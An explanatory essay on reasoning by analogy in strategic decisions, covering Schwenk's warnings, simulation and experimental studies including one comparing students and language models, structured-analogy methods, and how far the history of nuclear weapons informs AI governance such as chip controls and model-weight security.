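# Reasoning by analogy in strategic decisions: insight and distortion

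## What is reasoning by analogy, and why did Schwenk see a danger in it?

Reasoning by analogy means drawing a conclusion about an unfamiliar case from a familiar one that resembles it. It is common in strategic decisions, which are large and hard to reverse, such as which market a company should enter, which business it should buy, or how a government should treat a new technology. Data on such questions are scarce, and few people can work out the answer from first principles, so decision-makers ask what the situation resembles and what worked last time. Analogies are also common in debates about AI, where some writers draw lessons from the history of nuclear weapons and others from biological evolution.

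### The parts of an analogy

The familiar case is called the *source* and the new case is called the *target*. Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin (2005) brought these terms from psychology into the study of business strategy in *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds*. *Mapping* means matching parts and relations in the source with those in the target.

Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, give the example of a drone manufacturer that is considering charging customers for each hour of flight instead of selling them drones. The manufacturer would keep and maintain the machines. The analogy most likely to come to mind is the razor-and-blade model, in which a company earns its profit on the blades rather than the razor. Both cases have a durable product and repeat payments. These are *surface similarities*, shared features that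 do not affect the outcome. The outcome depends on who pays when something wears out. The razor company profits from worn blades, whereas the drone company would have to pay for spare parts and repairs. A difference like this, which affects whether the lesson of one case applies to the other, is a *disanalogy*. Here it more or less reverses the lesson, since a company that rents out drones wants them to last.

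Rolls-Royce's "power by the hour" arrangement for jet engines is a less obvious analogy but a better one. Rolls-Royce keeps the engine, charges by use and takes on operating risks that customers used to bear. The two cases are alike in the causes that produce the outcome, which is called a *structural similarity*.

To get this right, the manufacturer has to retrieve both sources from memory, map each onto its own situation, and then choose between them, a step that Sen and colleagues call matching. People often retrieve a source because of surface similarity, and they may stop at the first one that seems good enough.

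A deeper difficulty is that managers cannot directly check whether a source will improve their understanding of the target. Sen and colleagues treat each case as a diagram of causes. Let G<sub>T</sub> be the true diagram of the target, g<sub>T</sub> the manager's own picture of it, and g<sub>i</sub> the manager's picture of some source. The source is worth using only if g<sub>i</sub> is closer to G<sub>T</sub> than g<sub>T</sub> already is. But nobody can see G<sub>T</sub> at the time of the decision, so the manager can only compare the source with g<sub>T</sub>, the same incomplete picture that made an analogy necessary. In practice, the manager makes this comparison using a *representation*, a short list of features that he or she treats as important. If repair costs are not on the list, razors look like a very good match.

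### Finding an answer and persuading others

People use analogies to find answers, as the founders of JustPark did when they applied Airbnb's model to unused parking spaces. They also use them to persuade, as when an executive compares a company to a well-oiled machine or a season's work to a sports match.

An analogy used to work out an answer needs structural similarity, because the answer will fail if the causes in the two situations differ. Surface similarity is often enough to persuade an audience, provided the analogy is vivid and familiar. Trouble starts when an analogy that someone chose because the board would grasp it quickly becomes the reason for the decision, without anyone having checked the causes.

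### Schwenk's warning

In *Cognitive simplification processes in strategic decision‐making*, the management scholar Charles Schwenk (1984) treated strategic decisions as a special kind of decision under uncertainty, with four tasks: formulating goals, identifying the problem, generating alternatives, and evaluating and selecting among them. He summarised psychologists' research on cognitive simplifications, the short cuts people take when a problem is too big to think through fully, and discussed how these might affect executives carrying out those tasks.

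Reasoning by analogy is one such short cut. It can enter at any of the four tasks, but it probably does the most damage early. Suppose the drone manufacturer decides at the outset that it is in a razor business. It has then defined its problem as how to sell more consumables, and every option it lists will be a way of doing that. Even a careful evaluation at the end may compare only wrong answers.

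The danger in any simplification is that it leaves things out. When the source is simple and the target is complex, people tend not to discuss the parts of the target that have no counterpart in the source, even though nobody has decided that those parts are unimportant. *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making* describes a related problem, which is that an analogy cuts short the search for information. This helps when there is little time, but it also means that decision-makers stop looking while they still have things to learn.

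Duhaime and Schwenk (1985), in *Conjectures on Cognitive Simplification in Acquisition and Divestment Decision Making*, extended the argument to buying and selling businesses. They proposed that executives may simplify these complex, ambiguous decisions when defining the problem, and supported this with examples from field research and the business press. Sen and colleagues cite the article for the risk that a poorly chosen analogy will lead to overconfidence, misapplied lessons and ill-conceived acquisitions or divestments.

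In the late 1990s the internet portal Lycos bought Tripod, a company that helped people build home pages, and its managers argued for weeks over whether to absorb the new business or keep it as a separate brand. According to Gavetti and colleagues, they decided by analogy with traditional media companies, which kept separate brands but shared back offices. Lycos wanted to be a large media company, so it did the same. The analogy ended the argument, but that is not evidence that it gave the right answer.

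The other case is Enron, an energy company that moved into trading broadband capacity because its executives thought the market would come to resemble those for gas and electricity. But bandwidth did not suit the standard contracts that made trading efficient in the older markets. According to McKinsey, carrying capacity the last mile to customers also cost more than the team had expected, and within months the company was looking for a buyer for the business.

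### How good was the evidence?

Neither of Schwenk's two articles measures how often executives err. The first applies laboratory findings to executives' decisions and discusses possible effects. The second adds examples, which can show that an error is possible but not how often it occurs. Schwenk was open about these limits. He gave a 1982 working paper, *Cognitive bias in strategic decision-making*, the subtitle "some conjectures" and used the word "conjectures" again in the title of the 1985 article.

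Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate how much analogies mislead executives. Executives have experience, advisers and usually more time than experimental subjects, which might protect them. But their problems are also harder, and they may wait years to learn whether they chose well. Kodak successfully modelled its film and camera business on Gillette's razors and blades, but later went badly wrong by treating digital images as if they were film. Collecting more such stories would not show whether analogies generally helped or hurt companies like Kodak. That would require evidence on all the analogies their executives used, including the ones that led to nothing memorable.

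The claim that people turn to analogies when they are unsure has better support. Chan, Paletz and Schunn (2012) studied people working on complex problems outside the laboratory and found that expressions of uncertainty predicted the use of an analogy, after which uncertainty fell back to its usual level. In *Walking between decision models*, a case study of a medium-sized manufacturer trying to enter a new market, managers likewise used analogies when cause and effect were unclear, and moved on to other ways of deciding once the analogy had given them a theory of the problem or a recipe for handling it. Neither result means that the analogies were bad, and Gavetti and colleagues, who take a more favourable view than Schwenk, see using analogies this way as a sensible response to novelty. Still, a bad analogy might relieve doubt just as well as a good one, so people should not rely on the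 feeling that they have understood the problem.

### Gilovich's invented crisis

An experiment that predates Schwenk's article shows that incidental details can be enough to make people reason from a particular source. In *Seeing the past in the present*, the psychologist Gilovich (1981) gave students descriptions of an invented international crisis and asked them what should be done. The descriptions contained details that called to mind either the Second World War or Vietnam but had no bearing on which policy was right. Students who read the Second World War cues leaned towards using force, and those who read the Vietnam cues leaned towards staying out.

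Gilovich also asked the students how similar the crisis was to each of the two wars, and the groups gave much the same ratings. So the cues do not seem to have worked by convincing the students that the crisis was more like one war than the other. This is a problem for the obvious remedy of asking decision-makers what comparison they are relying on and then examining it, because Gilovich's students could have answered honestly without mentioning the comparison that had influenced them.

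It also limits what the experiment can show about Schwenk's worry. A student who picks up a mood from a stray detail is not mapping one situation onto another. The result bears more on which past events influence a judgement than on how well people reason from a source they have chosen openly and can discuss. McKinsey retells an experiment of this design as a warning to business leaders, generalising from students to executives as Schwenk did.

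### People and language models compared

Sen and colleagues studied open comparison and had their subjects choose between sources. Earlier laboratory studies had typically given people only one story and one problem. In the new study, 199 students at a business school in France read two stories. In one, a doctor treats a tumour by splitting a beam of radiation into several weaker beams that converge on it. The other, about dolphins, illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of generalising from only the cases that survived to be counted.

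Each student then had six minutes to work on one of two business problems. The first was about supplying a factory in a city, and its solution has the same split-and-converge structure as the radiation story. The second was about a pilot study in a human resources department whose results suffered from survivorship bias. Some students also received a hint that they could use one of the stories. The researchers gave the same material to eight language models and ran each model 16 times on each problem, both with and without the hint, for a total of 512 trials.

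Even with the hint, only 4 of 46 students solved the factory problem and 17 of 46 solved the human resources problem. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, who gave people one story and one problem, 14 of 28 succeeded after a hint. The problems differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that choosing a source is a separate difficulty.

To measure the choice separately from the solution, Sen and colleagues used two standard quantities:

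- *Precision* is the share of the analogies used that were the right ones.
- *Recall* is the share of the right analogies on offer that the subjects actually used.

Among the students who received no hint, the dolphin story was the right source for 59, and 13 of these said they had used it. It was the wrong source for the other 48, and none of them used it. Precision was therefore 13 out of 13, or 1.0, and recall was 13 out of 59, or about 0.22. Both figures were lower for the radiation story. It was the right source for 48 students, 3 of whom used it, and the wrong source for 59, 4 of whom used it. Its precision was therefore 3 out of 7, or about 0.43, and its recall was 3 out of 48, or about 0.06.

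With the hint, the students had a precision of 0.70 to 0.75 and a recall of 0.20 to 0.40. The models generally had a recall close to 1.0 but proposed more false matches. Three of the eight were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and their precision came close to the students'. All the models found matches except Mistral 7B, a small model that scored zero on both measures. Without the hint, most of the models had a precision and recall near zero.

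The models' high recall is not very impressive, because a solver who claims to have used both stories every time would score a recall of 1.0 with a precision of only 0.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that something similar is happening, and that models tend to treat the remark that a story may help as an instruction to use one. The students' precision of 0.70 to 0.75 is better than the 0.5 they would get by choosing between the two stories at random, but it hardly shows fine judgement.

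The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Most of the non-reasoning models, like the students, tended to be misled by surface similarity on the human resources problem, for example by moving from "targeted beams" to "targeted training programs". The reasoning models more often produced a coherent but wrong causal argument. They inferred from the splitting of the radiation beam that each department needed its own training programme instead of one for the whole organisation. That argument has nothing to do with survivorship bias, but a manager might well find it convincing.

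All eight models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek V3 and o3-mini, date from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, which are far stronger. Even in the study, the reasoning models closed most of the gap in precision when given a hint.

The students' results bear more directly on Schwenk's concern, but they offer only limited reassurance. The students most often failed by missing a good analogy, and adopted bad ones less often. However, they had read both stories minutes earlier and had nothing at stake. An executive who remembers one striking precedent may have no second one to weigh against it. The counts also rely on the students' own reports of which story they used, and Gilovich's experiment gives some reason to distrust such reports. Following a bad analogy can also do more harm than missing a good one. A company that overlooks a useful precedent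 may still find the answer another way or hear it from someone who noticed the precedent, but a company that follows a false one may have paid for an acquisition before it discovers the mistake.

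## When does an analogy help a company choose a strategy?

Schwenk counted analogy among the shortcuts that can mislead executives. Giovanni Gavetti and Jan Rivkin of Harvard Business School were more hopeful about it in *How Strategists Really Think*, a 2005 article in Harvard Business Review. According to Carroll and Sørensen (2024), in *Strategy Theory Using Analogy*, Gavetti and Rivkin advised executives to work out why a strategy succeeded in the source, and then to compare the source and the target with those reasons in mind. Gavetti and Rivkin's examples included the toy chain Toys "R" Us, which benefited from an analogy, and Enron, which did not.

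### A toy supermarket and a market for bandwidth

Charles Lazarus founded Toys "R" Us in the 1950s on an explicit analogy with the supermarket. He called his shop the Baby Furniture and Toy Supermarket until the sign at a new site required a shorter name. Gavetti and colleagues describe the formula he borrowed as exhaustive selection, low prices and margins, and high volume. These parts depend on one another, because low margins are profitable only if a shop sells a great deal, and the selection and prices bring in enough customers to do that. A toy seller who copied only the low prices might have lost money, so much of the analogy's value lay in copying all the parts together. Thomas Stemberg, a former supermarket executive, later founded Staples after asking whether he could create a Toys "R" Us for office supplies.

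Enron started from the other end. It already had a solution, which was trading, and went looking for markets that might need it. Its executives had a list of the characteristics they wanted:

- fragmented demand
- rapid change, caused by deregulation or new technology
- complex and capital-intensive distribution
- long sales cycles
- opaque pricing
- a mismatch between long-term supply contracts and short-term swings in demand

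Enron expanded from gas and electricity into coal, steel, paper, weather derivatives and broadband. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, expected broadband to start as "a very inefficient market" and later resemble the older ones. The broadband venture looked disastrous even in Enron's financial reports, which generally made the company seem healthier than it was.

Lazarus and Enron's executives both reasoned by analogy, and it is easy to say afterwards whose analogies were right. Gavetti and colleagues built a computer simulation to judge analogies without relying on hindsight. They set the causes in the simulation themselves, so they could measure how much a good or bad analogy was worth.

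### How the simulation works

Each simulated firm makes nine choices between 0 and 1, grouped into three policies of three choices each. One policy might be manufacturing, with choices about automation or factory size. A policy counts as 1 if at least two of its three choices are 1, and otherwise as 0. There are 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 complete strategies but only 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 combinations of policy values, so each combination can be produced by 64 different strategies.

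The computer randomly draws a number between 0 and 1 as the contribution of each choice, and a firm's performance is the average of its nine contributions. In the main runs, a choice's contribution depends on the option taken and on the other two policies, so a firm cannot find the best strategy by settling one policy at a time.

Industries differ in four observable features, which in the paper's illustration are economies of scale, the cost to customers of switching supplier, the variety of customers' tastes, and reliance on the internet. Each feature has two possible values, so there are 16 industries, made up of the target and 15 possible sources. Each of the first three features has a probability of 0.5 of affecting the contribution of any given choice, while the fourth has no effect. If two industries differ on a feature that affects a choice, the contribution of that choice in one industry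 is unrelated to its contribution in the other.

A firm that uses analogy then goes through four steps:

1. It starts with a memory of the industries it knows. For each one, the computer has recorded which of the eight policy combinations performed best on average.
2. It looks for a known industry that matches the target on every feature in its representation. If there is none, it drops the feature it considers least important and looks again.
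3. It copies the policies that worked best in that source and fills in the detailed choices at random.
4. It improves its strategy by changing one choice at a time, and stops when no single change would help.

The comparison firm has no memory of other industries. It begins with a random strategy and goes straight to the last step. In the main runs, both kinds of firm must keep their starting policies and can change only the details within them.

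### What the simulated firms gained

Gavetti and colleagues measured performance as a share of the best that any strategy could achieve in the target industry. The table shows the long-run advantage over the comparison firm for four kinds of firm that used analogies, grouped by how many of the 15 other industries they knew.

| Features in the firm's representation | Knows 10% of industries | Knows 50% | Knows 100% |
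|---|---|---|---|
| All three relevant features | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.146 |
| One relevant feature | 0.065 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| The irrelevant feature first, then two relevant ones | 0.055 | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| Only the irrelevant feature | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.059 |

Broad experience raised the advantage of firms that attended to the right features from about 7% to about 15% of the best attainable performance. It barely helped firms that attended only to the wrong feature, whose advantage stayed between 5.3% and 5.9% at every level of experience tested.

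The figure of 0.146 is a best case, however. In the model, a firm that knows all 15 industries and attends to all three relevant features will always find the one industry that differs from the target only in the irrelevant feature. That industry's best policies are also the target's best policies, but few real companies have such a close match to copy. At the other end of the table, a firm that knows 10% of industries knows only one or two. With so few to choose from, even a perfect representation adds little.

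Depth of experience mattered much less than breadth. By depth, Gavetti and colleagues mean the share of detailed strategies a firm has surveyed in each source industry before judging which policies work there. For firms with the best representation, the advantage was 0.119 at a depth of 1% and 0.141 at a depth of 10%, or about six of the 64 ways of carrying out each policy combination. It reached 0.146 at 25% and then stopped rising. Knowing which industry to learn from mattered more than studying it thoroughly. Gavetti and colleagues conclude that diversified companies should move managers between divisions if those managers already understand well what drives results, and otherwise leave them in place longer.

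The researchers chose the settings for all these results because analogy is most powerful there. In these runs, policies depend heavily on one another, but the details within a policy do not. If the details interact as well, copied policies leave too much undecided, and a firm can easily get stuck on a mediocre strategy in the right general area. If nothing interacts, all firms that are free to change their policies eventually reach the best strategy, and a good analogy only gets them there sooner. The supermarket formula seems closer to the settings the researchers chose, since its main policies make sense only together.

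An analogy also helps more when it settles more of the strategy. In a version with 15 choices, the best-informed firms had an advantage of 0.162 when the choices formed five policies of three, but 0.109 when they formed three policies of five.

### Why even a false analogy helped

The oddest result is in the bottom row of the table, where firms that chose their source by a feature with no effect on anything still did better than the comparison firms. Gavetti and colleagues attribute this to luck, since a source that matches the target on the irrelevant feature may happen to match it on some relevant ones too.

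The model's settings make it possible to estimate how much luck was available, though the paper does not include this calculation. Suppose the source differs from the target on *d* relevant features. The contribution of a choice is the same in both industries only if none of those *d* features affects it, and the probability of that is 0.5<sup>*d*</sup>. A firm that knows every industry and looks only at the irrelevant feature has seven matching sources. Three of them differ from the target on one relevant feature, three differ on two, and one differs on all three. If the firm picks evenly among the seven, the average share of contributions that carry over unchanged is

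(3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125) / 7 ≈ 0.34.

About a third of what the firm learned from its "false" source was true of the target. For a firm that picks one of the 15 industries at random, the same calculation gives about 38%. Attending to the irrelevant feature was slightly worse than choosing at random because insisting on a match there rules out the target's twin. The benefit came from having any source at all, in a model where every industry is related to every other. How far this holds outside the model depends on how much real industries have in common, which we can't learn from the simulation.

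Lycos drew on an analogy with traditional media companies when it decided to keep the Tripod brand. The decision worked out well, although even some managers who supported it thought the analogy was dubious.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the firms without an analogy had to keep their randomly assigned policies, whereas a real company can abandon a bad pricing policy. When Gavetti and colleagues let firms change their policies, those with very good representations gained nothing, because they had started in the right place, while those with poor representations gained a lot. Firms that held firmly to a poor analogy typically ended up worse off than firms that had started at random and could change anything. Much of the apparent benefit of a false analogy thus seems to come from the comparison with firms that could not change their policies.

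This is close to what Schwenk feared, and it suggests treating an analogy as a starting point. In the model, this precaution does no harm if the analogy is good and helps a great deal if it is bad. But experience can make people less willing to take it. Gavetti and colleagues suggest that Enron's long practice in trading gas and electricity may have made it slower to adapt when broadband turned out to be different.

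### Farjoun's objections

The simulation compared analogy only with blind trial and error, but the paper made the larger claim that analogy may also be better than deduction (reasoning from general principles and data) in situations that are both new and complex. Farjoun (2008), in *Strategy Making, Novelty and Analogical Reasoning*, objected that the paper used weak versions of both alternatives. It described deduction as the work of a perfectly rational planner whom complexity would defeat, and trial and error as a random walk. Real managers do better than either. Before Jeff Bezos decided to sell books online, he investigated 20 categories of retail goods, assessed the risks and analysed how online selling would differ from conventional selling. Drug companies use theory to decide which experiments to run.

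Other methods were missing altogether, such as writing scenarios of how an industry might develop, or thinking through what would follow if some part of it changed. Farjoun's example is Fred Smith, who brought the hub-and-spoke system to air express. Smith reached that strategy through a disanalogy, starting from the premise that shipping parcels is very different from moving passengers.

Farjoun also questioned the picture of an industry as a fixed landscape on which firms look for the highest point. The biopharmaceutical company Millennium expected medicine to become more personalised, and used partnerships, acquisitions and public speeches to push its industry in that direction. Such a company is partly creating the situation it faces, so there may not yet be a settled situation to compare with an earlier case.

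The simulated firms also search without rivals who react to them. In 1993 the electronics retailer Circuit City opened CarMax, a chain of used-car outlets, because it thought the used-car trade resembled electronics retailing in the 1970s. Farjoun pointed out that such a venture may succeed partly because established dealers ignore the newcomer or cannot adapt. That would have little to do with how well the two industries match.

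Finally, the first choice matters a great deal in the simulation, because afterwards a firm can move only in small steps and never revises its representation. Real firms can enter a market on a small scale and learn which features matter before they commit.

*Response to Farjoun's 'Strategy making, novelty, and analogical reasoning'* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2008) argues that their approach leaves room for firms that shape their surroundings, and that any theory has to reduce the many ways of thinking to a few types. The second point is a fair defence of the model, but it does not answer the complaint that the model compares analogy with weak alternatives. Farjoun offered examples rather than a test, so he did not show that scenarios or careful analysis would beat a good analogy. He accepted that analogy can work well in complex and moderately new situations, such as an established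 company entering an established industry. The simulation supports a narrower claim than the original, that a well-chosen analogy is better than starting without guidance when policies depend on one another. It does not show whether an analogy is better than a short analysis of the data.

### Checking an analogy before acting on it

Some evidence suggests that a simple routine can improve the use of analogies. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32% of the time. Others listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and noted what outcome each implied. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and these were right 46% of the time.

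*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), a working version of the same paper, gives more detail. The conflicts, most of them disguised, included a hostile takeover bid and a nurses' pay dispute. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. The administrator's rule was to take the outcome of the analogy the expert rated most similar. Forecasts were 38% accurate for experts who thought of only one analogy and 56% accurate for those who thought of two or more. Accuracy reached 60% when experts had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one. In the 22 cases where experts' own predictions went against their analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

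The sample was small, and the 60% figure rests on 23 forecasts. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and people who can recall several similar conflicts may be better forecasters anyway. Still, the benefit of having several analogies fits the simulation's finding about breadth. The benefit of first-hand experience fits its finding about depth less well, perhaps because real people, unlike simulated firms, can misremember or misunderstand a case they know only from reports.

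Carroll and Sørensen offer a way to test which similarities matter, something a similarity rating does not show. They use the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between horizontal and vertical relations. *Horizontal relations* are similarities between features of the source and their counterparts in the target. *Vertical relations* are the causal links between a single case's features and its outcome. By Carroll and Sørensen's test, an analogy is trustworthy only if the source's vertical relations would also hold in the target.

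The founders of Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, pitched it to investors as Tripadvisor for jobs. Both sites offer free access, rely on user reviews and earn money from advertising and referrals. But a bad job usually does more harm than a bad hotel, and employees may be reluctant to describe a bad employer in public. Counting similarities and differences cannot show whether the analogy is sound, because anyone can make either list longer.

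Carroll and Sørensen instead ask why Tripadvisor succeeded. One account is that many people travel and are happy to write about it for nothing, so the site gets varied and credible reviews far more cheaply than a professional guide could. Most of this plausibly holds for Glassdoor, since many people have jobs, but the account depends on people being willing to write, so employees' reluctance could be a serious obstacle. Another account is that Tripadvisor makes money because hotels bid against each other to advertise next to particular searches. Employers have vacancies less often than hotels have empty rooms, and jobs are less standardised, so an auction might not work as well for Glassdoor. The same source can therefore be a good guide to attracting users but a poorer one to making money from them.

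To build an analogy this way, a manager starts with the desired outcome and finds a source that has achieved it. The manager then sets out the causes of that outcome as an argument, looks for a counterpart to each cause in the target, and checks whether any known difference would prevent the same result. Carroll and Sørensen also suggest trying a source that failed, since a target that resembles the failure as closely as the success may be heading for trouble. Because the person who proposes an analogy often has an interest in it, they recommend bringing in a disinterested expert. The method still requires judgement, because people often disagree about why a company succeeded, and a wrong account of the source will produce a wrong verdict on the analogy.

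Enron's list of market characteristics consisted of horizontal relations. It left out the vertical relations, meaning how those characteristics made money for a gas trader. Opaque prices and mismatched contracts may explain why customers would pay for a middleman, but they do not explain how the middleman is able to trade. For that, Enron had relied on standard contracts, which did not suit bandwidth. A trader also needs technology that works and companies willing to deal with it, but broadband technology was unproven and the dominant telecom companies largely resented Enron's arrival. Even Enron's success in gas and electricity, the source of the analogy, was worth checking, since Gavetti and colleagues describe it only as "apparent".

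This is easier to see in hindsight. Lay knew that broadband was not yet like gas, and was betting that it would become so. But with the test, Enron would have moved from a general sense of likeness to the specific question of whether anyone could write a standard contract for bandwidth that buyers and sellers would accept. Enron could have tried to answer that with a few small trades before it built a business on the assumption that someone could.

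## What can the history of nuclear weapons tell us about governing AI?

Nuclear weapons are now one of the most common sources of analogies about AI policy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the media. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. By contrast, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries must regulate AI now "just as with the atom back then" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

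Wright drew an analogy with a crash programme to build a weapon, and Barrot drew one with the rules that came later. The analogy with nuclear history, like Glassdoor's with Tripadvisor, may be a good guide to some questions and a poor guide to others.

### Four claims under one comparison

People use the comparison to support at least four claims, each of which needs a different similarity to hold:

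- **AI could cause a catastrophe.** This needs only a similar scale of harm, however different the technologies are in other ways.
- **States will race to build it.** Governments must expect a large advantage from being ahead, or fear being behind.
- **An international agency could inspect it.** There must be something that inspectors can find and measure, and governments must be willing to let them in.
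- **Governments could control it through a scarce input.** There must be an input that developers cannot do without and that few suppliers can make.

We cannot judge how dangerous AI is from the history of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 60 people working on nuclear weapons, AI and national security. Participants thought the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons were certain and comparatively well understood, whereas those of AI were uncertain, changing, and spread across military and civilian life. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

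In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that cars, aeroplanes and drugs are the best analogy for AI for now, because they are useful products that can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He thinks the most powerful systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". This seems a sensible way to use the nuclear analogy, since evidence about what AI can do determines when it applies.

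On the second claim, most researchers who have studied the question agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes its position in the world, while AI's value rises gradually with its performance. But a gradual advantage can still be decisive. Amodei thinks that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If so, states have good reason to race, and the race may be harder to end than the nuclear one because there is no obvious point at which a country has enough.

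### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons against the objection that the two technologies are too different. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. Hatz included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI.

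This left 43 works in four problem areas: the early development and governance of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Works on domestic safety regulation draw largely on nuclear power, along with industries such as aviation, and are the most optimistic. Hatz's central finding is that researchers also use nuclear history as a source of concepts, warnings and policy options, and that none of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

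The concepts include mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for superintelligence because rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. Anyone who knows the original can easily grasp the idea, but it would work only if rivals could detect such a bid in time and stop it, and we cannot learn from Cold War history whether they could. Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines a nuclear arms race with a race for patents. In their model, investment in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Other researchers can check that result by examining the model's assumptions, whatever they think of the analogy.

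Some of the warnings require AI to resemble nuclear weapons more closely than Hatz's defence suggests. Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that developers should not postpone safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. That follows only if AI secrets leak about as easily as atomic bomb secrets did.

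Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a successful nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. That is fair, but such a conclusion depends mostly on knowledge of AI, while the nuclear case supplies a list of things to check.

Serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy, which makes it easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI but does not make the proposal more likely to work. The analogy may also keep people from considering other options, as Schwenk's account of early mistakes would lead us to expect. Horowitz and Kahn complain that nuclear-style proposals take time away from more practical ones.

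Few people who think the comparison is useless would have met Hatz's selection rules, because they seldom write papers drawing detailed lessons from it. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but it cannot show how often doing so leads to good policy.

### Computer chips as fissile material

One of the most developed proposals treats advanced computer chips like *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Whether the lesson applies to chips depends on why controlling fissile material works.

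Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, and few states can enrich uranium or extract plutonium on an industrial scale. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders is also relatively easy to notice. Each new bomb needs more fissile material, so a state that has made one is still subject to controls on that material.

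The first two of these causes have reasonable counterparts in AI. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train an advanced model, and more to run it for many users. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

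The analogy between AI chips and fissile material is weaker for detection. Chips are harder to find because they are not radioactive, and Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Unlike fissile material, chips also have partial substitutes. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware, and Chinese companies may learn to make comparable chips, especially if export controls give them a strong reason to try.

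The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons arises after training, when anyone who obtains a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them. Unlike someone who steals a bomb, a thief who steals weights can run as many copies of the model as the available hardware allows. Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer releases a model openly, little can prevent its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. This is a practical concern because China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries at the September 2026 Security Council meeting to promote open-source models.

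Hatz writes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through computing hardware, acknowledge that detection is difficult and that released weights have no nuclear parallel. They adopt the general logic of controlling an input rather than the details of the nuclear system.

Some conclusions hold despite these differences. Restricting chips can probably delay a rival. Horowitz and Kahn accept this, although they doubt that export controls can stop AI from spreading. Amodei calls US controls a major contributor to the American lead, though he runs a company that competes with Chinese developers. Chips might also help states verify an agreement they had already made. Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, concluded from studying nuclear arms control that verifying limits on AI could become manageable if inspectors focused on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance.

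Controlling chips cannot be relied on to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands for good, because the model could leak. The damage from a leak would depend on who obtained the model, since a copied model still needs chips to run. Someone who wants help with a single attack may need only a few chips, but a government that wants what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" needs a datacentre to run it. Chip controls are therefore likely to be more useful against a rival state than against a small group. Protection against small groups depends much more on keeping the weights secure, and the nuclear controls on materials offer little guidance on that.

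### Is AI too general for nuclear-style rules?

Horowitz and Kahn's broadest objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most geopolitically important use is in weapons. AI has uses across the economy, most of them commercial, so a system designed to stop its spread would restrict a lot of harmless activity. They would rather upgrade existing institutions, and their models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

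They also wrote in 2025 that it was uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people develop weapons of mass destruction. In a more recent essay, Amodei cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the danger is already clear in cybersecurity, and argues that biological risks may soon follow. If he is right, the case for binding rules is stronger than it was in 2025. But the objection about generality remains, because the same model may be able to find software flaws for an attacker and for the company trying to fix them.

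The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects to a different use of the comparison, as an argument for government control of AI companies. The argument is that no government would let a private company that had built nuclear weapons dictate terms to the army, so it should not let an AI company do so either. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Patel replies that AI is more like industrialisation than a single weapon. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, and free societies responded by banning or regulating dangerous uses instead of giving the state control of every factory. Patel adds that several companies can build advanced AI, so a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another.

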